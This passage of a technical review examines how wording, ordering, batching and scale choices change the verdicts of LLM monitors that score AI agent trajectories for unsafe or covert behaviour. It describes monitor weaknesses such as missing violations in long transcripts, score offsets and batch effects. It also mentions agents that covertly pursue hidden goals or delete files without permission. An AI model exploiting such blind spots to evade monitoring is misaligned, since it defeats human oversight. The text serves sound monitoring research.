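| Judge | Flip rate between reruns | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three pooled | Strict to lenient |
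|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect of any rewrite on three of the four small judges, and it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts after subtracting noise. The paper's abstract gives that figure as the maximum, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini after a change of syntax. The pooled effect was statistically significant for every small judge except GPT-5.4-mini. The results for GPT-5.4-mini are also the best argument for subtracting noise, since rewrites changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts and reruns alone changed 6.8%.

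The lenient policy covered the same risks with a higher bar for a violation, for instance "should avoid" in place of "must not". It changed between 32% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts. Of the 398 changes across those four judges, 397 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly do respond to the policy's content. A real change of policy changed Gemini's verdicts almost five times as often as an equivalent rewrite did, and DeepSeek's about twenty times as often. These numbers don't support Weng and colleagues' claim that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The study's results adequately support the narrower claim that, for three of the four small monitors, a cosmetic edit changes several verdicts in a hundred that a rerun would have left unchanged.

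GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, and its response to the lenient policy was entirely in the expected direction. This is good news for teams that can afford a large model, but the test used only 200 trajectories, too few to detect an effect of one or two points reliably. GPT-5.6-sol also disagreed with itself on 6.3% of rerun pairs, so noise could be hiding part of an effect. The team used the majority verdict of three reruns as each trajectory's anchor, and comparing a single run with that anchor further understates how sensitive a noisy judge is to wording. If a monitor escalates a case in 90% of runs under both wordings, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. Subtracting 18% from 12% would give an excess of about −6 points, even though the wording had no effect.

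### Flips on clear cases

ASSEBench makes it possible to test whether rewording the rubric changes only verdicts on which reasonable people would differ, because each trajectory has one human label under a strict reading and another under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues sampled 150 trajectories whose two labels differed, which they called ambiguous, and 150 whose labels matched, which they called clear.

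Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips occurred on clear trajectories after an equivalent rewrite. The paper calls these flips unreasonable, but the percentages include flips that a rerun would have produced. Half of the trajectories were clear and three of the five rewrites in the analysis were equivalent, so about 30% of flips would fall in this group if they were spread evenly. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31%, which looks like ordinary noise because this judge had no excess flips. Yet that share accounts for the entire deduction in the paper's overall grade for the judge, a Policy Invariance Score of 0.54 out of 1 with the label "fragile".

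The excess flip rate on clear trajectories alone is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. So wording also affects verdicts on cases that human readers agree on. A case can be clear to people and still lie near a particular model's threshold.

In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge wrongly called the trajectory unsafe in all three runs. After the team moved the policy's exceptions to the front, the verdict changed to safe, even though no exception applied. A test that measured only stability would have counted this correction as a failure.

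### Sensitivity depends on the rubric and the model

A model's sensitivity to wording can depend on the policy it is applying, so testing it under one policy is not enough. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second, differently organised policy, the pooled excess flip rates ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%, similar to the range under the first. But GPT-5.4-mini, which had been the least sensitive of the small judges under the first policy, was the most sensitive under the second.

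Different models also fail on different trajectories. For every pair of judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the trajectories on which either did. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried five types of judge prompt on 37 mostly older models and found that the most effective type depended heavily on the model. Their judges graded short chatbot answers, but the result agrees with the one on trajectories. A wording that works well with one monitor model may not suit its replacement.

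Text that has nothing to do with the policy's rules can also change verdicts. Weng and colleagues added version numbers, audit timestamps and notes about a review committee to the policy. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini changed most often, and a good part of its 10.5% must be noise, but noise alone shouldn't favour one verdict so heavily. The team guesses that official-looking metadata makes the policy seem stricter. If so, a company that pastes its monitoring rubric into a formal document template could raise its alert rate without changing any rules.

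All of these tests used a fairly short policy. Real monitoring prompts can run to hundreds of lines, and nobody has certified rewrites of that length as equivalent. A longer rubric has more places where an edit could change the result, but it may also specify the meaning more precisely, so it is hard to guess whether longer rubrics are more or less sensitive to wording.

### Ratings move more often than choices

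JudgeSense covers more models, 25 judges from eight developers, but none of them monitored agents. Its 880 items cover four tasks: rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, deciding whether a statement is true, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two chatbot responses. The rewordings were mild, such as asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct".

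With noise subtracted, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on response preference and 3.4 on relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Once they allowed for models from the same developer tending to share weaknesses, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

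Coherence was the only task with a graded scale, which makes it the closest of the four to a suspicion or severity score. A judge with five options has more neighbouring answers to shift to than one with two. To see how much this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) and repeated the calculation, and the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point, and many of them stayed within the same group.

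An escalation threshold groups scores in the same way, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how often a rewording would change what reviewers see, and the larger figure to how often it would change the number on the dashboard. Dividing the scores at a different point would give a different result, and on a 1–10 scale the effect of an edit will depend on how many scores lie next to the threshold.

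Among the judges steady enough to interpret, the loss on coherence varied widely, from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. In the Qwen 3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model was more sensitive on relevance than the 14-billion-parameter one. The lack of excess flips in GPT-5.6-sol is therefore weak evidence that larger monitors generally avoid this problem, especially as JudgeSense included no OpenAI models.

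No one independently confirmed that the JudgeSense wordings were equivalent. An automated check compared their answer options, the direction of the question and the vocabulary, but it can't show that two instructions set the same standard for a score of 4, so some of the loss on coherence may come from real differences in meaning. This is one reason to put more weight on the smaller effects that Weng and colleagues found with certified rewrites. Another is that their results came from monitors of agents.

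### Level and ranking

The number of flipped verdicts doesn't show whether a new wording scrambled the order of the trajectories, which weakens discrimination, or only moved all the scores up or down together, which is an offset.

Apollo Research measured changes in both scores and verdicts in its study of monitoring prompts. It started with a prompt of about 281 lines and removed one component at a time. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the severity of 1,094 coding-agent trajectories from 1 to 10. The trajectories cover five kinds of failure, including exposed credentials and unauthorised deletions.

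The mean absolute error measured the level of the scores. It is the average distance in points between a monitor's score and a reference score. Spearman's correlation measured their ranking. It compares only the order of the scores and equals 1 when the order is identical. With the full prompt, the error averaged 0.975 points and the correlation averaged 0.827. Apollo estimates that changes smaller than about 0.04 in the error or 0.05 in the correlation could be due to chance.

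| Change to the prompt | Change in error (points) | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the written reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Remove the severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Remove the worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Keep only the reasoning procedure | +0.471 | −0.021 |
| Condense the prompt to 34 lines | +0.173 | −0.053 |

Without the rubric, the models were told only to score by severity and use their judgment. They still ranked the trajectories in nearly the same order, but their scores moved further from the reference. Telling the models not to write out their reasoning worsened both the ranking and the scores. Apollo had turned off the models' built-in reasoning for these tests, and turning it on recovered most of the loss, so the effect would be smaller in a monitor that reasons by default.

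The clearest case is a larger cut to the prompt, in which Apollo removed the rubric, the worked example, the definition of the failure and most of the guidance, and kept only the procedure for reasoning through the transcript. For unauthorised deletions, the average error roughly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.24 points, but the rank correlation changed by no more than 0.001. A team that checked the shortened prompt only with AUROC or a rank correlation would have missed the increase in error.

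A more elaborate arrangement of language models produced Apollo's reference scores using the same rubric, so, as Apollo points out, it's unsurprising that a monitor without the rubric agrees with them less. The result is still useful to a team that wants its monitor to follow its rubric's definition of a 7. Mean absolute error ignores direction, so the table doesn't show whether the shortened prompts produced scores that were too high or too low. Deleting a rubric is also a much bigger change than rewording one.

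### Twelve prompts, one judge

Changing a judge's instructions can shift the overall level of its judgments even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six chatbot models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer with 12 different prompts at temperature 0. The prompts differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

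When the same judge scored the same answers from one target model, DeepSeek V3, under different prompts, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The prompt's wording mattered more than its structure or persona. With a claim-by-claim prompt and an expert persona, the three wordings gave 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%.

Zhang didn't rerun identical prompts, so we can't calculate an excess flip rate. But noise is unlikely to explain a range this wide. If 10% of verdicts differed between reruns, independently of one another, the harmful rate over 400 answers would typically vary by only about one percentage point. Zhang also didn't check that the 12 prompts ask for the same thing. The third wording in each group gave DeepSeek V3 its highest harmful rate, and in the persona prompts that wording describes the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".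 Zhang suspects that such phrases make the judge stricter. Whatever the cause, the effect looks like an offset, because the same wordings also led to stricter verdicts for most of the target models.

The order of the six target models was more stable than their rates. Changing the prompt reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, while models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often swapped places. Verdicts on individual answers were less stable than the ranking, and agreement between prompts, corrected for chance, averaged 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The model ranking averages over hundreds of answers per model, but a monitor has to rank single trajectories, so a stable model ranking is only weak evidence that a monitor's ranking would be stable.

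Sensitivity to wording also varied widely by subject. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, 3.5 points for cybercrime, and 0 points for harassment, where the judge found no harmful answers. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, a definition that fits malware instructions much better than song lyrics. When the rubric doesn't settle a case, incidental wording seems to influence the judge's verdict, which suggests that clearer rules would help more than searching for the perfect phrasing.

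### Prompts that change the ranking

Changing the wording can also change the ranking. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts for detecting agents that covertly pursue their own goals. Six frontier models wrote two prompts each, and the researchers wrote three simple ones as a baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, they picked the worst, median and best prompts on each of their two sets of synthetic trajectories and tested them on runs from more realistic environments.

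For one synthetic set, the prompts kept their order in the realistic test. The best prompt beat the median one, and the median beat the worst. For the other set, the best prompt did slightly worse than the median one, by less than the margin of error. So a weak prompt tends to stay weak on new data, but a search among good prompts may choose the top one partly by luck.

The two winning prompts reached partial AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.863 on the realistic runs, while a bare instruction, "Give a suspicion score (between 1 and 10) for the AI agent transcript", reached 0.735. This gap is larger than any in the studies of equivalent rewrites. It arises because the winning prompts describe what to look for, such as concealed objectives or access beyond what the task requires, and the bare instruction doesn't. Apollo's shortened prompts preserved the ranking of trajectories because they still specified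 which failure to grade and how to look for it.

Storf and colleagues also tried to fix particular mistakes by editing the prompt, but ran into what they call a "whack-a-mole" problem, in which an edit fixes some missed cases and creates false alarms elsewhere. In their example, telling the monitor to be more suspicious of file deletions makes it more suspicious of everything. They offer this to explain why further editing stopped helping. They didn't directly measure this general rise in suspicion, but it fits the offsets in Zhang's data.

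### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

A serious objection to the literature on prompt sensitivity is that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Hua and colleagues made this argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), according to Bellibatlu and colleagues' summary. A program that accepts only "Paris" will mark "The capital is Paris" as wrong. If a new prompt makes a model answer in full sentences, its measured accuracy falls even though its answers are just as correct as before. When Hua and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, the differences between prompts shrank.

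The objection applies less to the studies above, because they examine the grader itself, and a matching program is unlikely to misread a judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe". Still, Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that the software of Weng and colleagues couldn't parse. If each of these failures counts as a flip, the model's pooled excess flip rate rises from 7.6% to 26.6%, so most of the higher figure is a formatting problem. Research on how models interpret policies can reasonably leave such failures out, but a company running a monitor can't, because each unreadable answer either goes to a reviewer or gets a default score. A harmless edit to the prompt may also change how many unreadable answers there are.

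Stable verdicts across equivalent rewrites of a rubric may mean little, because a judge that ignores the rubric will also produce them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took medical chatbot answers from two models, had a third model turn each grading criterion into its opposite, and asked a judge for a verdict under both versions. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for the other's.

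The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and it was grading medical advice, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current monitors. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been correct. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend a drug and its opposite requires a warning against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. But when Bagaria and colleagues instead kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs, so the judge was apparently missing much of what it was supposed to read.

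Newer monitors do better on the strict-to-lenient test, where a real change of policy moved a large share of their verdicts in the right direction. The two kinds of test belong together because a low excess flip rate is reassuring only if the monitor also changes its verdicts when the policy changes.

### A shifted level and a fixed threshold

When a monitor has a fixed escalation threshold, a shift in its scores can do a lot of harm even if the ranking stays the same, and the excess flip rate may barely reflect it. Suppose a hypothetical monitor scores 100,000 trajectories and gives each the same score on every run. It gives 200 of them a 6, 50 a 7, and 50 a higher score. With a threshold of 7, reviewers get 100 cases.

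Suppose a new wording adds half a point to the monitor's assessments, enough to turn half of the 6s into 7s. Reviewers now get 200 cases instead of 100. The workload has doubled, although the excess flip rate is only 0.1% (100 changed verdicts in 100,000). A wording that subtracts half a point turns half of the 7s into 6s and leaves reviewers with 75 cases. The upward shift has the larger effect because low scores are far more common than high ones, so more trajectories score just below the threshold than just above it. The downward shift is harder to notice because reviewers just see slightly fewer cases that week, and any bad trajectory among the 25 missing cases goes unread.

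Flip rates from a benchmark don't carry over to a company's traffic, which is mostly routine. Half of the ASSEBench trajectories that Weng and colleagues tested were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. The direction of the flips is still concerning. If added metadata moved just 0.5% of a company's 100,000 harmless trajectories from safe to unsafe, the company would have 500 more alerts to review.

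The offset is fairly easy to measure, because run noise largely cancels over many trajectories. If a monitor's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as Yagubyan found for two small chatbot judges, one run of each wording on 1,000 trajectories would measure the average shift to within about 0.03 points, provided the wording affects all trajectories alike. The average can mislead if it doesn't. For example, a wording that raises only scores of 6 would hardly change the average over all traffic. The team should therefore also count how many trajectories reach the threshold before and after the edit, and adjust the threshold if that number has changed.

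## How the order of the inputs affects the score

Reordering the parts of a prompt can change a monitor's scores even when the wording stays the same. Because a language model processes each token using only the text before it, a rubric can affect how the model processes the transcript only if it comes before the transcript. If the model writes several scores in one response, earlier scores can also influence later ones.

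Most teams choose one order and keep it, so its effect is the same in every run and rerunning the prompt won't reveal it. To measure the effect, a team can swap only the order, score the same trajectories twice in each order, and compute the excess flip rate as it would for a rewording. The team should also count how many verdicts change in each direction. If 35 of 40 changed verdicts go from "ignore" to "escalate", the new order makes the monitor stricter. If 20 go each way, reviewers get the same number of cases as before, but 20 of them are different.

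### Order of the score options

A rubric that lists a description of each score resembles a multiple-choice question, and models often favour options in particular positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured this bias in six open-weight models that judged text quality. They showed each judge the same five score descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would have picked each position 20% of the time.

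On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. So if a rubric runs from 1 to 10, one model may tend to give high scores and its replacement low ones, even with the same prompt.

The bias was about equally strong at every temperature from 0 to 1, and telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Giving them two worked examples for reference, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was strongest with either two or nine options, which is a concern because many monitors use a ten-point scale.

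No developer would use most of the ten orders, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic choice, listing the scores from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. Switching to the 5-to-1 order changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores on four sets of chatbot answers, and 32% to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Most of the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by one point. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was slightly higher with the 5-to-1 order, so the conventional order isn't necessarily better. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23% of GPT-4o's scores.

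Li and colleagues used temperature 0 but didn't rerun the identical prompt, so some of these changes must be noise. In a later study on one of the same datasets, about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's scores changed when it was rerun at temperature 0. If GPT-4o is similar, noise explains roughly a quarter of the changes Li and colleagues found.

In that later study, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 stood for "excellent", and then converted the scores back. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score. The table compares how often four of their seven judges did so on a ten-point scale with how often they repeated their own score under the normal rubric.

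| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score with the scale reversed | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.6% | 62.3% | 33.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 50.0% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 58.9% | 15.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.9% | 57.5% | 12.4 points |

Gemma-4-31B is the most sensitive of the four to the reversal, though it would look the most robust without the rerun column. As with rewordings, the noisier judges may be more sensitive than their losses suggest. The loss exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets. On a dataset with questions grouped by capability, safety was the second most affected group.

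For a monitor, this means that a team switching between a scale where 10 means "certainly safe" and one where 10 means "certainly misbehaving" can't just subtract each score from 11 and keep its old threshold. All the judges in these three studies graded text, and the size of the effects in monitors of agents remains unmeasured in this literature.

### Order of the criteria

Some monitors score several things in one answer, such as mishandled credentials, unauthorised deletions and misleading reports. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement by having judges score short stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. They rotated the list of criteria and did not change the scale.

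The position of a criterion affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. This measure exaggerates the effect a little because chance alone would produce some gap, but the statistical tests allow for that. The judges had to give scores without explanations, so a monitor that discusses the evidence for each criterion before scoring may behave differently.

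Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared separate calls with a single call for all the criteria. In the single call, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct marked more criteria as satisfied at every position in the rubric, with the largest increases at the early and middle positions. The larger GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less. The single call also reduced agreement between repeated runs in seven of eight settings, so it can add run noise as well as an offset.

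The closest evidence from agent monitors comes from Weng and colleagues, who moved a policy's exceptions to the front but did not change the order of the criteria.

### Rubric before or after the transcript

If the rubric comes before the transcript, the model can process each tool call with the rubric in context, but in a long transcript, tens of thousands of tokens may separate the rubric from the score. Putting the rubric last keeps it close to the score, but the model then processes the whole transcript without it. Either order could work better, and which one does may depend on the transcript's length.

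None of the studies above compares the two layouts, and they don't all use the same one. Xu and colleagues put the text before the rubric, and Li and colleagues put the text after it. The monitor prompt in *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) starts with a long scorecard, then gives the trajectory, and ends with a short reminder of the task. Putting the rubric first saves money, because a server can process a shared opening once and reuse the result for every transcript. A team that changes the layout should measure the monitor's scores again, even if the change was only meant to save money.

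### Place of the evidence in a long transcript

Language models tend to use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near the beginning or end. A monitor might therefore give the same forbidden payment a lower suspicion score in the middle of a long run than at the end.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues built a test that could measure how the position of a violation affects the scores of agent monitors. They took runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays the friends she owes, and they inserted a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person, at the beginning, middle or end. They also added harmless emails and file searches to vary the length. But they report how the scores changed with length and not with position, so their results don't show whether monitors did worse when the violation was in the middle.

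When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a general monitor scoring on a 1–5 scale, the average difference in suspicion scores between bad and harmless runs shrank to almost nothing in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. The team restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation by splitting the work into two calls, one that extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger and one that scored only the ledger. This isn't a fair test of the two-step design, because the extraction prompts described the type of violation to look for and the general monitor's prompt did not.

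*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent trajectories from 2 to 64 turns, always placing the telling detail at the midpoint. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this drop. Because the detail was always at the midpoint, these results can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of the amount of text around it.

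Moving an event to test the effect of position can also change what the event means. In the deployment-script case, a warning about the copied password is useful before the agent commits the script but much less useful a day later. A fair test would move a self-contained violation among unrelated tasks, keep the total length fixed, and rerun each version.

### Several transcripts in one call

To save money, a team may put several transcripts in one prompt and ask for a list of scores. Each transcript's score can then depend on its position in the prompt and on the transcripts around it.

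Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five open-weight models judge 2,000 social-media comments and 2,000 short exam answers in batches of 25. Dealing the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed 4% to 8%, and numerical noise changed no more than about 2%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their verdicts. On restaurant and shop reviews, where the right rating is usually obvious, the five smaller models changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts, so the problem is again worst for borderline cases.

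The models' stated probabilities did not indicate that a grade might change. One small model marked a correct exam answer "correct" with a probability of 0.97 when it saw the answer alone, but "partial" with a probability of 1.00 in one of the batches.

Xie and Alanwar also tested how an item's neighbours in the batch affect its verdict. When they reordered only the neighbours, the verdict changed 4% of the time for items in the first position and about 10% to 12% of the time in the other positions tested. The model writes the first verdict before any other, so earlier verdicts can't affect it. In another experiment, they stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and replaced its earlier verdicts with those from a different batch, which changed 7% to 23% of the verdicts it then wrote. Replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%.

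These effects hardly showed up in accuracy measures. AUROC was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher in batches than for single items. Part of the reason is that a small disturbance in scores can flip many verdicts. In a simple model with normally distributed scores and a threshold at the median, a disturbance that accounts for only 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of verdicts.

Batching can also produce an offset. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it read them one at a time but only 31% in batches, although its AUROC was slightly higher in batches. A threshold set on single comments would have missed many cases in the batches. The 2025 paper *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* found a similar pattern in LLM judges of search results. Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro scored passages much lower in a batch than alone, except for those at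 the very front, while GPT-4o's scores barely changed.

Earlier verdicts can push later ones in either direction. In a contrast effect, a harsh verdict makes a lenient one more likely afterwards. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in one call, and repeated this with the proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of that gap arises because each batch held the same 30 proposals, so the ones left after an acceptance were slightly weaker on average. This could explain at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points, and a contrast effect remained for all three judges when Li and Ding adjusted for the quality of each proposal.

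Batches also differed in overall strictness. In the fitted model, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical GPT-5.4-mini batch would have about a 25% chance in a fairly strict batch and a 75% chance in a fairly lenient one.

Anchoring has the opposite effect, moving the score towards a number the model has already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges whose input includes an earlier score, for instance one passed on by a previous stage. The same situation could arise in layered monitoring if the second monitor sees the first one's score. The second monitor's agreement would then be weaker evidence than an independent reading, so it's safer to pass on the transcript without the score.

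None of these experiments batched agent trajectories. The closest that monitors come to batching is scoring many steps of one run in a single answer. Those scores can legitimately depend on each other, since an earlier step can explain a later one. A test would have to separate the influence of the earlier steps from the influence of their scores.

### Order of two candidates

Position bias first became well known in judges that compare two answers, and many evaluators now run each comparison in both orders. In Yagubyan's repeat tests, the first answer, labelled A, won most trials on 21 of 29 questions (72%) for GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 (59%) for GPT-4.1-mini. A judge with no position bias would produce a result at least as lopsided as GPT-4o-mini's about 2% of the time and one at least as lopsided as GPT-4.1-mini's about 46% of the time, so only the GPT-4o-mini result is good evidence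 of a bias.

Even the 72% may reflect more than position. Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials, so if "A" always meant the answer shown first, a judge with a firm preference for one answer would have said "A" in about half of its trials. But on half of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in at least 96% of trials. Either it chose by position almost regardless of content, or "A" stood for one fixed answer and part of the 72% reflects a real preference for that answer.

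A fixed order can also hide the bias completely. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because it always showed the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have received a perfect score.

These pairwise results apply only partly to monitors that score one trajectory at a time, because such a monitor has no second candidate to favour and a percentage of wins can't be converted into points on a suspicion scale. Xu and colleagues' results show that models also favour certain positions in lists of score options, but the direction and size of that bias must be measured separately. The pairwise results would apply more directly to a monitor that reads two trajectories and picks the more suspicious one.

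### Random order, balanced order and single calls

If a team can't find a neutral order, it can vary the order between runs. As an invented example, suppose the monitor would average 6.6 in the deployment-script case without any order effect. Listing the scores from 1 to 10 adds 0.6, and listing them from 10 to 1 subtracts 0.6. If every run lists them from 1 to 10, the average is 7.2, which is above the threshold of 7, and the team can't detect the extra 0.6 from the spread of the results.

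If the team picks one of the two orders at random for each run, the scores scatter around 7.2 for one order and 6.0 for the other. With ordinary run noise of 0.5 points, the standard deviation rises to about 0.8. This makes the monitor look less reliable, but it turns a hidden offset into visible noise that averaging can reduce. The average of 16 runs would typically land within about 0.2 points of 6.6. Using each order exactly eight times is better, because the two shifts cancel and only the run noise is left.

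Averaging cancels the error in this example because the two shifts are equal and opposite. If one order added 0.6 and the other 0.2, the average would still be 0.4 too high. Randomizing the order also does little for a monitor that reads each trajectory only once, because it replaces a consistent error with an unpredictable one.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, averaging over ten balanced orders of the score options improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the benefit. Ten repeats of one fixed order gave only 8% of it, but the judges ran at temperature 0, where repeats barely differ, so this comparison overstates the advantage of varying the order. Kim and colleagues averaged one normal and one reversed score in 20 settings. In no setting was this clearly better than both averaging two normal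 scores and averaging two reversed ones.

Shuffling the score options can also reduce agreement with reference scores, as it did for Qwen3-8B on all four of Li and colleagues' datasets. A monitoring team would therefore do better to alternate between ascending and descending score lists and fully shuffle only the criteria, which have no natural order.

Shuffling helps less when items are judged in batches. Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, and 52% to 60% of the verdict flips between two sets of batches remained, partly because shuffling a batch doesn't change which items are in it. A majority vote over 15 different random batches still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. More runs can't fix this, because the majority vote converges on the verdict the item typically gets in a batch.

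Averaging over shuffled batches can also distort comparisons between groups, such as the trajectories of an old and a new agent. Li and Ding show that averaging can reliably find the best item in a pool but can misstate the difference in quality between two groups, no matter how many runs are averaged. The same contextual effect changes the chance of acceptance much more for an item that starts at 50% than for one that starts at 95%, so it doesn't cancel out when the groups are compared.

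Scoring each transcript in a separate call prevents other transcripts from influencing its score. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items, with the shared instructions cached on the server to recover most of the added cost. For agent monitoring, the added cost is small even without caching. With a 3,000-token rubric and 30,000-token transcripts, batching could save at most about 9% of the input tokens, because the model has to read every transcript either way.

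## Score scales and calibration

A trajectory's suspicion score can be ambiguous even if it is the same on every run and under every prompt. A 7 could represent a probability, a grade of severity or only a position in a ranking.

### Probability, severity or rank

If a suspicion score is a probability, it can be checked against outcomes. About thirty of every hundred trajectories scored 0.3 should turn out to be bad, and a company can use such scores to estimate how many real cases are in its review queue. A severity grade can only be checked against the grades that careful reviewers would give under the same rubric. A rank means only that higher-scoring trajectories look worse than lower-scoring ones, which is enough to pick out the week's fifty worst transcripts but not to show whether any of them is bad.

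Many researchers use monitor scores as ranks, whatever the prompt asks for. METR's monitor outputs a probability, but METR sets its threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs, so only the order of the scores matters. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, treats suspicion scores from 0 to 100 the same way, with a separate threshold for each model. One of the best prompts from Storf and colleagues describes scores of 7 to 10 as "clear patterns of unauthorized behavior with minimal plausible alternative explanations". This wording describes the strength of the evidence, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean a probability of 60% or 95%.

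### Yes or no, 1 to 10, 1 to 100

Storf and colleagues chose the 1–10 scale after comparing four formats with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their two synthetic datasets: one yes/no answer, the mean of five yes/no answers, one score from 1 to 10, and one score from 1 to 100. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the partial AUROC was 0.269 for one yes/no answer, 0.495 for the mean of five, and 0.905 for one score from 1 to 10, which cost a fifth as much as the five answers.

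These three figures may not be directly comparable. The first two come from what the paper calls the base configuration, but the written results don't name the model or dataset behind the 0.905. The paper also states that the test suppressed the monitors' reasoning, although the prompts it prints ask for an analysis before the answer. The paper reports a significant gain for the 1–10 scale over a single yes/no answer, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

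The very low figure for yes/no answers also depends on how partial AUROC is calculated. A yes/no monitor has one detection rate and one false positive rate, which give a single point on the ROC curve, and the usual calculation joins that point to the corners with straight lines. If the false positive rate is above 20%, the partial AUROC is 0.1 times the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. A monitor that caught 94% of bad runs and flagged 35% of harmless ones would get 0.27. With the same detection rate and 5% false positives, it would get about 0.83. A yes/no monitor can therefore do well if the model happens to use a suitable threshold, but the team has little control over that threshold.

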